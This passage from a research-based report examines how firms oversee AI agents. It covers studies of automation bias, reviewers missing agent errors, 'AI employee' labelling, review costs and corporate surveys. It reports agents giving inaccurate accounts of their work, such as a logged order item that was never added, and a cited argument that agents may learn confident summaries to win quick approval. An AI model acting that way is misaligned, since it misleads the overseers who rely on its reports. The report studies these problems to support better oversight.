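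In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In another task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a restaurant order. The participant believed the log, but the order contained only two.

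In the second study, participants judged finished work and often accepted a wrong answer because the steps leading to it seemed reasonable. Reasonable steps are weak evidence that an answer is right, since an agent can visit the right website and still copy the wrong figure. Participants also trusted answers because they came with supporting screenshots, sometimes without looking at every screenshot.

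People are much more likely to catch an error when it causes a visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks did not detect. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the undetected defects while remaining highly confident.

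Many of the people who missed these defects had done some checking. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others found evidence of it but misread it. An employer who measured clicks or time on screen could therefore mistake this activity for careful review. Dissanayake and colleagues had interviewed 12 regular users of AI beforehand, and one described checking an agent's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

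The experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used four shortcuts when they reviewed an agent's work:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

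One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although different models often make the same errors.

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary because there was more output than anyone could read. Some are clearly reasonable. Reading test results, for example, is much faster than reading code and works well if the tests are good. But the developers also found the agent's code harder to understand than their own and felt they had to review everything again each time the agent fixed something, so careful review took more work.

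Most of these developers worked for well-resourced companies, and cost had little effect on how they oversaw agents. So people take shortcuts even without pressure to save money. Cost pressure might make shortcuts more common, but this study could not show whether it does.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem will get worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent that keeps asking for permission teaches people to approve without reading. If the developer then trains the agent on those approvals as signs of success, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that people approve quickly. This is a position paper, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test whether training has this effect. The studies of automation and the interviews with developers provide better support for the earlier steps in the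 argument.

### When the agent has a job title

Some firms now give agents names, job descriptions and a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Boston University and the consulting firm BCG surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. They found that 23% worked for organisations that listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart.

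Wiles and colleagues then tested whether the label affects checking. They gave managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors, either budgets or job descriptions. Managers in the same field got the same documents. The researchers told some managers that the documents were drafted by an AI tool, others by an AI employee called ALEX-3, and others by a human employee called Alex. The analysis covered 813 managers.

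Across all of them, the label made no statistically significant difference. But it did make a difference among managers whose organisations already listed agents on a chart:

| Outcome for these managers | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of error checking, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Asked for another review when asking could cost them money | 50% | about 72% |
| Share of responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | about 42% |
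| Share they assigned to the AI system | 19% | about 27% |

Managers' accuracy scores were about 16% lower when they thought an AI employee, ALEX-3, had written the documents. The score counts both the errors they caught and whether the things they flagged were really errors. Naming a human employee as the author did not have the same effect, so managers were not simply treating ALEX-3 as another member of staff.

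The managers who checked less well were also more likely to ask for someone else to check. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Wiles as saying, "They're just kind of kicking it down the road." A firm might then pay for two reviews and get less from the first. If the second reviewer also assumed that someone else was responsible, the firm could add reviewers and still catch fewer errors.

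The finding has some weaknesses. If 23% of the 813 managers came from organisations with agents on a chart, only about 60 of those managers saw each label. The descriptions also differed in length of service, as the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool, while the ALEX-3 group read that it had worked for them for six months. Some managers may have trusted ALEX-3 because of this apparent track record. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, so the track record is less likely to explain the whole difference.

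The experiment did not examine why firms put agents on their organisation charts. A firm that counts its savings in full-time equivalents already describes software in terms of the employees it replaces, so it might also call an agent an employee. If so, trying to cut labour costs could lead managers to use language that weakens checking, even if the review budget stays the same. The survey gives this idea only slight support. Managers whose leaders described AI as automation or as a teammate worried more about their own jobs, but they were also more optimistic about AI. The label did not change whether managers preferred to spend money on improving the AI or on hiring people.

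### What restores attention

Visible failures most clearly get people to look again. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that discovering a made-up reference "snapped me out of it". But Dissanayake and colleagues could not tell from the interviews whether people stay alert after the immediate problem has passed. Automatic checks can make more failures visible and give reviewers a reason to look closely at particular cases, though a passed check may also reassure reviewers about errors it was not designed to catch.

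Better displays have had mixed results. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared summaries of an agent's work. People caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Across all answers, right and wrong, they took about nine minutes per task with the list and six and a half with the flowchart. Each summary came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

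The researchers then built that list into a full interface and tested it on 12 new people, who judged eight answers each. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants took about 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new interface, compared with 271 seconds with the old one. But the published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with each interface. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. A firm that bought such an interface would save review time, but its reviewers might be more confident when they accept wrong answers.

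That 54% is well below the 80% in the invoice example. It also comes from people who knew they were taking part in a test, judged one answer at a time and spent nearly four minutes on each. Web research differs from checking invoices, so a firm should not use the figure as its estimate of d. But it is a reason to measure d rather than assume that reviewers catch most errors.

A firm can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors among the agent's outputs, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. If it plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 27, it can be fairly confident that they catch between about 40% and 68% of errors of that kind. At $1.50 a review, the extra reviews cost $75, and someone also has to design the errors and make sure that nobody pays a false invoice. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the result could overstate how many real errors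 reviewers catch.

Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, because they would see errors more often. The flight-simulator experiment offers some support for this, since people noticed more failures when the system's reliability kept changing. But Bainbridge warned against artificially making a machine fail more often, because its operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that some errors are tests, and afterwards which ones, might avoid this.

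Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. A firm can get these figures from its existing logs, but they are hard to interpret. Reviews may get shorter because people have stopped reading or because the agent has improved and needs less checking. Planted errors can help distinguish the two. Managers might also use the figures to judge employees' performance, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge is a form of workplace surveillance.

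Many of their other proposals take up working time, including regular breaks, moving people between tasks, having reviewers write down their own decision before seeing the agent's, and having them regularly do the work without AI. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators in industrial plants could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Processing invoices by hand for four hours every two weeks would take up 5% of a full-time reviewer's time, or the equivalent of one full-time post across a team of 20.

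Mitchell and colleagues also recommend training, although the 2010 review found that training does not prevent automation bias. Training could still be worthwhile because it can maintain the kind of knowledge the accountants lost, even if it does not make people look more carefully.

Wiles recommends making one person clearly responsible for each agent, which costs less and lets everyone know who will answer for the agent's mistakes. The experiment offers some indirect support for this, because managers checked better when they felt more responsible, but it did not test naming an owner. The named person would also need enough time to check. If a firm made one employee responsible for 30 agents on top of a full set of other duties, it would know whom to blame for an error but would be no more likely to catch it.

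Mitchell and colleagues would also remove productivity targets that discourage careful checking and keep reviewers separate from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. A firm that had adopted the agent to meet a savings target would find both changes harder to make.

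## What surveys of larger firms show about motives and oversight

Consultancies regularly ask executives why their firms use AI, how much freedom they give their agents and what the agents cost to run. The surveys described here did not compare firms' motives with their spending on oversight, so they can't show whether cost-cutting firms oversee their agents less. But they show how common human approval still is, and how hard a fair comparison would be.

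### What a proper test would need

To find out whether a labour-cost motive leads firms to check less, a researcher would need to know several things about each firm:

- its main reason for adopting the agent, preferably from documents written at the time
- its spending on oversight per decision, including the time of people who review the agent's work alongside other duties
- how often the agent is wrong, and how many of its errors get through
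- the firm's size
- the stakes of the tasks it gave the agent

Without the error rate, the researcher could not tell a careless firm from one with a better agent. Firm size matters because a large firm can spread the cost of an oversight team over many agents. Large firms are also further ahead in adopting agents. In McKinsey's latest annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents beyond pilots, compared with 22% of those from smaller organisations.

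The stakes of the task are probably the biggest difficulty. A firm that wants quick savings may start with simple, repetitive work in which errors cost little. It would then spend little on checking, and it would be right to. Suppose every firm spends one minute checking a low-stakes decision and six minutes checking a high-stakes one, but firms with different motives automate different work:

| | Firms seeking savings | Firms seeking growth |
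| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of decisions that are low-stakes | 80% | 30% |
| Share that are high-stakes | 20% | 70% |
| Average checking per decision | 2 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

A survey that recorded only motives and average checking time would show cost-cutting firms checking less than half as much as the other firms, even though both groups treat the same decision the same way.

Some evidence suggests that firms start with easy work. Pralong (2026) points out in *McKinsey senior partner*, a Fortune article, that chief executives like to cite contact centres and software coding as AI successes, but that firms had already standardised this work for reasons unrelated to AI. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), a survey of 501 US business and technology leaders, only 15% said their organisations used coordinated groups of agents at scale across departments. Many of these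 organisations used them for low-risk work that brought little return.

But standardised work isn't always low-stakes, and firms that want to save on wages may automate the work where they spend the most on them. Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents most often reported cost reductions from AI in supply chains, service operations and manufacturing, and extra revenue in marketing and sales. An agent that orders the wrong part can stop a factory, while a poor draft of an advertisement may do almost no harm. If cost-cutting firms tend to automate the riskier work, they should check it more than other firms check theirs, so a survey finding of equal checking would mean they check too little. Researchers therefore have to measure the stakes, because even the direction of the bias is uncertain.

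### Most agents still need people

Bain & Company surveyed 951 companies in 2026 and found that only 7% were running fully autonomous agents in production. The most common arrangement, at 38%, required human approval. In another 32%, the agent worked within set limits and a person took over cases it could not handle confidently.

The last two arrangements need different amounts of labour. If people approve every case, the cost of review grows with the number of cases. If they review only the exceptions, the cost depends on how many cases the agent passes to them. Reviewing only the exceptions is usually cheaper, but nobody reads the cases where the agent is confidently wrong, and the tests described earlier suggest there can be many of those.

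Bain regards human oversight of important decisions as the right policy for now, and is more worried about firms' business cases. If a firm calculates its savings as though no person will be involved, then sends a large share of decisions to people, it won't get the savings its finance director approved. Bain does not say how many firms made this mistake, but its figures suggest that disappointing savings are common. Among the companies surveyed, 37% had aimed to cut costs by 11% to 20%, yet nearly 40% of those that measured their results had cut costs by 10% or less.

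Bain also found that 44% of firms planned to pay for generative AI and agents with savings from earlier automation. If those savings were smaller than expected, the new project starts short of money, which could make its reviewers an obvious choice for cuts. Bain did not ask whether firms had cut reviewers for this reason.

One comparison in the survey bears indirectly on whether firms save money by checking less. Of the companies that met their targets, 50% had agents that worked within guardrails or with full autonomy, compared with 38% of those that fell short. The companies that met their targets were therefore less likely to have a person approve everything.

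Part of the explanation may be that requiring fewer approvals reduces wage costs. But these companies may also have had better agents, cleaner data or easier tasks, any of which would let them save more and check less without doing harm. Some may have only appeared to meet their targets, because they dropped reviews and didn't count the resulting errors. Bain would have needed the companies' error rates to distinguish these explanations.

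### When checking uses up the saving

In the earlier invoice example, a clerk costs $5 an invoice, the agent $0.50 and a review $1.50. If a firm handles 10,000 invoices a month and its business case assumed that nobody would check them, it expects to save $45,000 a month. Reviewing every invoice would reduce that saving to $30,000.

| What people do | Saving before error losses | Saving after error losses |
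| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, as the business case assumed | $45,000 | $35,000 |
| Approve every invoice | $30,000 | $28,000 |
| Review the riskiest 10% | $43,500 | $39,100 |
| Process the riskiest 10% by hand | $40,000 | $37,000 |

Approving every invoice uses up a third of the expected saving. The firm can recover most of that by reviewing only the invoices that the agent flags as risky, if the flags are as good as the example assumes. It could also have clerks process the flagged invoices from scratch, which costs more than reviewing them but may suit invoices that are hard to check. (The figure in the table assumes that the clerks make no errors.)

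Dropping the approvals altogether would raise the recorded saving by half, back to $45,000. If each error costs $50, this would be better than approving everything, but if each costs $150, it would cut the true saving from $24,000 to $15,000.

Sometimes an AI agent won't save money however the firm checks its work. If a review cost $4.30, nearly as much as having a clerk do the work, and each error cost $500, the firm would lose money whether it reviewed every invoice, none or only the flagged ones, so it would do better to keep its clerks.

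Bain advises firms to be honest about the economics rather than rush to full autonomy. It suggests that finance directors check what earlier automation saved before they approve more. If the last programme delivered 60% of its target, they should plan the next one on that basis. Bain also recommends that firms simplify a process before automating it and, as Wiles does, that they decide in advance who will answer for an agent's serious mistakes.

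Bain reports that AI cut the time Amazon's tax teams spend on each update to value-added tax rules from 26 minutes to 2. Experts accept 80% of the AI's summaries without changes. The acceptance rate alone can't show whether this is a good result, because experts who had stopped reading carefully would also accept most of the summaries.

### Growth, innovation and rules for human review

McKinsey surveys people about why their organisations use AI and whether those organisations have rules for human review. In one survey, Tinkoff and colleagues questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. They classed only 92 respondents as "AI high performers", meaning those who attributed at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and said it had brought significant value.

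About four-fifths of both high performers and other respondents said their organisations wanted efficiency from AI. But 74% of high performers also wanted growth, compared with 47% of the rest, and 65% wanted innovation, compared with 49%. In the previous edition of the survey, *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), 65% of high performers had decided how and when a person needs to check the AI's output, compared with 23% of the rest.

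The surveys don't show that firms pursuing growth take more care over human review, because McKinsey grouped respondents by profit rather than by motive, and most respondents whose firms pursue growth are not high performers. In 2025, 82% of the 109 high performers (about 89) and half of the 1,644 others (822) said their organisations wanted growth.

If motive made no difference to review among high performers or among everyone else, about 27% of respondents whose organisations wanted growth would have rules for human review, compared with 24% of those whose organisations did not want growth. The gap of 42 percentage points between high performers and everyone else would therefore produce a gap of only three points between motives. The real gap could be larger or smaller. McKinsey could calculate it from its own data, but neither report includes it.

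The surveys also do not show which firms had a labour-cost motive as this report defines it. Respondents could choose several goals, and McKinsey gave reducing costs by automating workflows as its example of efficiency. A firm that bought an agent mainly to cut its wage bill would give the same answer on efficiency as a firm that saw savings as a secondary benefit.

Even the link between rules and profit has several possible explanations. Good rules may help firms profit from AI. But high performers were also more than three times as likely as others to be expanding their use of agents in most business functions, and a firm that relies on agents every day needs more rules than one running a small trial. The same person reported both the profits and the rules, so an enthusiastic respondent might have exaggerated both.

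Singla and colleagues estimated how much each of 31 factors contributes to explaining high performance, using a statistical method that accounts for overlap between the factors. Rules for human review were among the most important. This doesn't show whether the rules or the high performance came first, though, and every management practice they tested was associated with higher value from AI, as one would expect if well-run firms simply do most things better. Wilkinson (2026), in *McKinsey's State Of AI*, reports a similar criticism of the survey's finding that high performers spend more on AI. The spending may not have caused their success, and other heavy spenders may have failed.

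A firm can also have rules for human review without doing more of it. A firm that decides to pay all invoices under $1,000 without checking them has determined when it needs a person, and could truthfully tell McKinsey so. Once a firm has worked out which decisions need a person, it can stop checking the others, which may explain why successful firms in McKinsey's survey had more rules for human review while successful firms in Bain's gave their agents more freedom.

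### Running costs and scaled-back agents

Agents have proved expensive for some firms, which adds to the pressure on budgets. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries and territories, reports that 49% of organisations had delayed or scaled back agents when costs began to outweigh benefits. That figure includes some organisations that only raised doubts, because KPMG asked whether they had "questioned, delayed or scaled back" their agents, according to PPC Land's *KPMG finds 49% cut AI agent rollouts when costs outran value* (2026). When Tinkoff and colleagues asked whether operating costs had constrained the use of AI, only about 20% said yes.

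The earlier calculation showed that an agent's running cost does not affect whether a review pays for itself, but a manager who still had to meet the original savings target might cut the review anyway. KPMG's result suggests that many firms at least consider using fewer agents instead. KPMG asked only about deployment, so its result cannot show how many firms kept their agents and cut reviews.

Only 35% of organisations in the global survey had full visibility of their AI's operating costs. The other 65% are unlikely to know what oversight costs either, since reviewers' time is usually harder to trace than a supplier's bill. The share with "very clear" guidance on when people should override AI was also 35%.

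Two of KPMG's figures that look like evidence of human oversight concern AI spending, and neither shows that anyone checks what an agent produces. *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (KPMG, 2026), a press release on a survey of 204 leaders of large US organisations, reports that 66% had "monitoring dashboards" and 61% had "approval processes". KPMG's slides on the same survey (2026) show that the dashboards monitor AI costs and that the approval processes include a cost review.

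KPMG's US surveys include a few questions about human control. In the survey for the third quarter of 2026, 74% of organisations required cost reviews before approving a project, while 49% had defined high-risk situations in which AI must not decide alone. A firm in which people approve everything doesn't need to define such situations, so the other 51% may not have been careless.

An earlier survey of 130 US leaders, in KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), found that 60% stopped agents from using sensitive data without human oversight, and nearly half required human involvement in high-risk work. The later survey asked different questions, so we can't compare the two to tell whether oversight has grown or shrunk.

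Even when a survey repeats a question, the answers may not show a reliable trend. In the same survey, the share of organisations deploying agents fell from 42% to 26% in one quarter. KPMG said that leading firms were not pulling back, and that some leaders had adopted stricter definitions of an agent. If firms stop calling their simpler tools agents, the share of agents under human review could rise even if the amount of review stays the same.

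A lack of skills, as well as a lack of money, can limit oversight. In a KPMG survey of 100 leaders of large US banks in the second quarter of 2026, 41% named human oversight skills as one of the biggest challenges in deploying agents. Even a bank that has set aside enough money for reviewers may check its agents too little if it cannot find or train capable ones.

In Deloitte's survey of 501 leaders, 70% similarly did not feel that they could trust and govern agents, although 61% expected most agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. Half said their organisations were not investing enough in preparing their workforce for AI. Most of the leaders Deloitte interviewed said they were adding agents to existing processes rather than redesigning the processes, partly because this can bring earlier returns. But this approach may keep checks that firms designed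 to catch clerks' mistakes and that miss agents' mistakes.

Human oversight also includes the power to stop an agent, and firms may be slow to use it. According to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that exceeded its approved costs. An agent that handles 10,000 invoices a month processes about 1,400 in three working days. If it sent one payment in ten to the wrong place, a three-day delay in stopping it would mean about 140 wrong payments. However, Deloitte asked about overspending, and some firms may be able to stop a harmful agent faster.

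### What an executive's answer can show

All of these surveys record what people say about their organisations' policies and results, not how many hours anyone spends checking. "Human approval required" could describe a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each decision or one who clicks through hundreds in a morning. Executives and senior managers may not know which it is, because they are more likely to have approved a review policy than to carry it out. They made up about 72% of the respondents who told McKinsey in 2026 how AI had affected their own work.

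The firms that run the surveys also sell services in this market, and they tend to associate success with the practices they sell. Bain, which advises companies on redesigning their operations, found that successful companies treated process redesign as a job for the chief executive. McKinsey found that the leading practices matched its own programme for AI transformations.

*88% of enterprises now use or test AI agents* (Steele, 2026) reports a survey by the software company Zapier of 513 managers and executives at US organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Where more than half of an organisation's agents were part of broader automated workflows, 77% of respondents said agents completed over 60% of their tasks without human intervention. At other organisations, only 8% of respondents said this. The results favour automated workflows, which Zapier sells. Zapier says workflows bring in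 people at set points, so nobody has to watch every step. But firms may also find it easier to build workflows around simple tasks, which agents would finish alone more often anyway.

The sellers' figures may still be accurate despite their commercial interest. In Zapier's survey, only 30% of respondents across all organisations using agents said agents completed over 60% of their tasks without human intervention, a result that does little to promote the automation Zapier sells. It also fits Bain's finding that few firms run fully autonomous agents. The sellers' explanations of why some firms succeed deserve more suspicion than their counts of how many firms still involve people.

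McKinsey may already have the data for a better comparison. Tinkoff and colleagues mention that 552 people answered the survey in both 2025 and 2026. Among those whose organisations had no rules for human review in 2025, McKinsey could compare organisations that wanted only efficiency with those that also wanted growth or innovation, and see which were more likely to have rules a year later. The motive would then have been recorded before the rules were adopted. McKinsey would need to account for each organisation's size and the work it had automated, and the result would still concern rules rather than hours or errors.

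## What surveys of small and mid-sized firms show

Small firms have a reason to oversee an agent less closely, whatever their motive for buying it. Some oversight costs the same no matter how many cases the agent handles, so a firm of fifteen people, with few cases, pays more per case.

### What oversight costs a firm of fifteen

In the invoice example, suppose the firm of fifteen handles 300 invoices a month and a larger one handles 10,000. At $40 an hour, a full-time employee costs $6,400 a month. Suppose also that each firm needs ten hours a month, or $400, to maintain the agent's settings and the system that flags risky invoices. Checking a random sample of 150 invoices to estimate the error rate costs $225.

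| Monthly cost | Per invoice at 300 a month | Per invoice at 10,000 a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-time overseer, $6,400 | $21.33 | $0.64 |
| Settings and flags, $400 | $1.33 | $0.04 |
| Random sample, $225 | $0.75 | $0.02 |

The small firm can't hire someone to watch the agent, because that person would cost over four times as much per invoice as the clerk did. The owner or the agent's user has to watch the agent between other duties, and people with several tasks are the most prone to automation complacency.

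Fixed costs also affect which checks are worthwhile. In the original example, reviewing only the flagged invoices saved $0.41 more per invoice than reviewing none. That saves the large firm $4,100 a month but the small firm only $123, and the small firm would have to spend $400 on the settings and flags. For the small firm, reviewing nothing is cheaper if an error costs less than about $94, and reviewing everything is cheaper if it costs more. The small firm might therefore check much less than the large firm or much more, depending on the cost of an error, even with the same agent and motive.

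Suppliers can lower these costs by building the flags into the product, as Microsoft does by marking low-confidence values. The customer still has to find out how well the flags work on its own invoices. A small firm checking 30 invoices a month would need five months to reach a sample of 150, and the supplier may have changed the model by then.

Owners keep the savings and also pay for the firm's errors, so they have less reason to ignore those errors than a manager with a savings target does. An owner may also know every supplier by name. It isn't obvious in advance whether small firms will oversee their agents worse than large ones.

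### Checking in British firms

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Research* (2026) compares human oversight across firms of different sizes. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025, and 700 of them used AI. Of those 700 firms, 67% reported significant human input or checking of AI's outputs or decisions, 17% reported some, 10% a little and 2% none.

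The smallest firms did not report less oversight than the largest:

- Among micro firms, with 5 to 9 employees, 87% reported at least some input or checking.
- Among mid-sized firms, with 50 to 249, 77% did.
- Among large firms, with 250 or more, 87% did.

The report gives no figure for firms with 10 to 49 employees. That figure was probably a little below 87%, since there are too few mid-sized firms to lower the overall average to 84% by themselves. The dip among mid-sized firms is also uncertain. The report's adoption rates suggest that this group contained about 140 AI users, so chance alone could shift the result by about seven percentage points in either direction.

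The survey didn't measure who checked or for how long, so it can't show whether the owner of a micro firm reads everything, a large firm has staff for the job and a mid-sized firm has neither. It also combined "input" with "checking", so a person who wrote a detailed prompt and published the result unread could truthfully report significant input. The exact wording of the question is unclear because the published chart carries the wording of a different question, about how many staff the firm expects to use AI.

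Firms of different sizes also used AI for different things. Among firms using or planning to use AI, 81% of micro firms named creative and content work, compared with 77% overall, and 75% of large firms named automation, compared with 47% overall. Two firms could therefore give the same answer about oversight when one is a shop whose owner proofreads an advertisement and the other is a large company that checks a sample of automated decisions.

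The survey provides little evidence about agents. Only 7% of the firms using AI reported having agentic AI. The department gave robotic process automation as an example of agentic AI, so some of those firms may have been running rule-based software. The survey also missed any AI that employees used without telling the person responsible for technology.

In follow-up interviews with 100 businesses, most firms that used AI said someone always reviewed its output, usually the person who had asked for it. At one micro firm that used ChatGPT to write blog posts, whoever produced a post had to know enough about the subject to proofread it. Only a few firms had a set procedure, usually a checklist.

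Some firms, both small and large, reported using AI without oversight. A small construction company used Copilot and ChatGPT about once a month for basic tasks and did not monitor them. A large firm in the group covering agriculture, manufacturing and energy used ChatGPT to save time and said, "There is no oversight required."

### Whether the British survey can test motives

The department also asked firms why they were interested in adopting AI or using more of it. Of the 942 firms that answered, 65% named efficiency or productivity, 12% named cost reduction, and 5% named better quality or accuracy. Some of these firms were only planning to use AI or considering it.

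The report does not break down oversight by firms' reasons for adopting AI, so it can't show whether those cutting costs checked less. The department could make this comparison for the firms that already used AI. If 12% of the 700 users named cost reduction, that group would contain 84 firms. A gap of less than about 11 percentage points between them and the other users in the share reporting significant checking could be due to chance, so the comparison could easily miss a smaller effect.

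As in McKinsey's surveys, an answer of "efficiency" doesn't reliably show whether a firm wants fewer staff. Two of the firms interviewed might both have chosen that answer, though their motives differed. A mid-sized information and communication firm said it used AI to get more from each person rather than to reduce the number of people. A micro retailer in the West Midlands expected AI to save a lot of money and said, "we also don't need that large amount of staff".

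A micro retailer in the West Midlands, possibly the same one, told the interviewers that AI "gets it wrong quite a lot of times" when it writes emails and articles. The errors had caused trouble with refunds and put false information into advertising. If it was the same firm, it wanted to save on labour costs and had problems with AI errors, but the report does not record whether it had cut any checking.

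Small firms may leave less evidence of their motives than large ones. Mid-sized and large firms often calculated the return on an AI investment before buying, while micro and small firms tended to experiment. One micro firm called its decisions "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary". Of all the firms using AI, 27% said they had spent nothing on it in 2024. A firm that starts with a free tool is unlikely to write a business case, so researchers will probably have no record of whether it counted the wages saved but left out the cost of checking the AI's work.

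### Confidence and controls in Australia

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) covers larger organisations and more specific safeguards. The research company surveyed 418 people who influenced AI strategy at organisations that had at least 20 employees and were using or introducing AI. It gave each organisation two points for every safeguard in place, from a list of 45, and one point for every safeguard planned, then converted the total into a score out of 100.

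The average score was 43, and it rose with size:

| Employees | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 20–99 | 40 |
| 100–249 | 41 |
| 250–999 | 45 |
| 1,000 or more | 47 |

Fifth Quadrant suggests that larger organisations have more resources for this work, which fits the fixed-cost mechanism. Experience probably explains part of the gap too. Organisations that had used AI for at least four years scored 12 points higher than the others, and 35% of the largest had used it that long, compared with 12% of the smallest. If experience made the same difference at every size, it would account for nearly three points of the seven-point gap between the largest and smallest groups.

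The score also includes much that isn't human oversight, such as setting up a risk committee and publicly reporting on an AI system's limitations. A firm of 30 people may not need a committee if the people who would sit on it already work in the same office. The smallest organisations were about as likely as the rest to report the safeguard closest to human oversight, a way for people to intervene in critical AI decisions. The figures were 39% for the smallest organisations and 37% overall, which implies about 36% for those with 100 or more employees. The smallest group had only 97 organisations, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

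Fifth Quadrant found that 58% of respondents were highly confident in their organisation's arrangements for human control, but only 23% had put "specific oversight and control measures" in place. The 23% is not a measure of how many had working human oversight, because it refers to measures designed for AI that learns or acts autonomously, which an organisation using only a writing assistant might not need. A larger share, 37%, had a way for people to intervene. Using that figure reduces the gap between confidence and practice from 35 percentage points to 21.

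The 23% figure is more worrying for the 37% of organisations that used agents. Even if every organisation with these special measures used agents, nearly two-fifths of agent users had none. Those organisations may still have had a person approving each action, so this doesn't show that their agents ran unsupervised.

Organisations that used AI for riskier purposes, such as recruitment or legal work, had more safeguards. The highest-risk group scored 58 on average, compared with 34 for the lowest. Organisations may have matched their safeguards to the risks, but the difference could also reflect how much they used AI. The risk measure counts how many of ten risky technologies and uses an organisation has, so the highest-risk group also contains the heaviest users, who had more experience and more reason to set up safeguards of every kind.

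Fifth Quadrant says it investigated what drives firms to adopt AI, but its report gives results only for outcomes. For example, 30% of respondents said AI had fully achieved better productivity and use of resources. A firm can achieve that without having adopted AI to save on wages, so the Index can't show whether that motive affects oversight.

Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, a 2026 follow-up, covers nearly 250 organisations that assessed themselves with an online version of the Index. Only 17% had oversight measures designed for autonomous systems, and another 25% planned them. 20% had robust ways to detect unintended consequences or declining performance once a system was in use. More organisations (53%) had involved their leaders in discussions of responsible AI, which costs less than monitoring a system every week.

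The fall from 23% to 17% does not show that organisations cut oversight, because these organisations chose to assess themselves and the follow-up doesn't track the original 418. The second sample also had much larger shares at both extremes, with 31% of organisations in the lowest category, up from 17%, and 21% in the highest, up from 12%. Fifth Quadrant still treats the similar average scores, 43 and 44, as a sign that both samples reflect the national picture. The follow-up gives no results by firm size.

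### A monthly survey of smaller Australian firms

Fifth Quadrant also surveys at least 400 small and mid-sized firms each month for Australia's National AI Centre. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports that 43% of these firms used AI between December 2025 and February 2026. About half of the firms using AI had its output checked before it affected customers, which was the most common safeguard.

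The questions differ, which may partly explain why this looks much worse than the British result, in which 94% reported at least a little input or checking. The Australian question is about checking output before it reaches a customer, and a firm that uses AI only to analyse its own sales has no such output. But 54% of the firms using or planning to use AI named content generation, and much of that content probably does reach customers, so some of the firms without this check probably needed it.

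The firms most concerned about human control may not be using AI. Among those with no plans to adopt it, about 65% said they distrusted AI's decisions or strongly preferred to keep people in control. If these firms later adopt AI because their competitors have, they may check it more carefully than today's users do, but they may also find the checking too expensive.

Saadeldin does not report why firms adopted AI. The National AI Centre's *AI adoption tracker*, a dashboard for the survey data, covers the outcomes firms expect and the safeguards they use. The centre could therefore compare the safeguards at firms that expect lower costs with those at firms that expect growth. One month of data would include only about 170 AI users, but a year would include about 2,000, enough to detect a much smaller difference than the British survey could.

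### What the OECD asked, and what it left out

The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) reports on 2,018 small and mid-sized firms in 12 countries, which the OECD reached through online platforms such as Amazon and Rakuten in late 2025 and early 2026. The sample does not represent small firms in general. It includes 1,376 firms from Japan and only 23 from the United States, and nearly three-quarters of the firms had fewer than ten employees.

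Of these firms, 61% used AI. The OECD classed 76% of the users as "novices", meaning they used ready-made tools for isolated tasks. Only 3.6% of users, or about 45 firms, had deployed agents, mainly for multi-step work such as managing bookings, invoices or marketing campaigns. Most of the firms behind these figures were Japanese.

The survey asked about the benefits of digital tools in general, not about reasons for adopting AI. Firms could choose up to three benefits. The most common choice was automating processes (42%), followed by reaching more customers (33%) and better monitoring of activities (30%). The monitoring figure refers to using software to track the business, so it doesn't measure oversight of the software itself. Saving on wages was not an option, so a firm that wanted to cut labour costs would probably have chosen automation, as would many firms with other motives.

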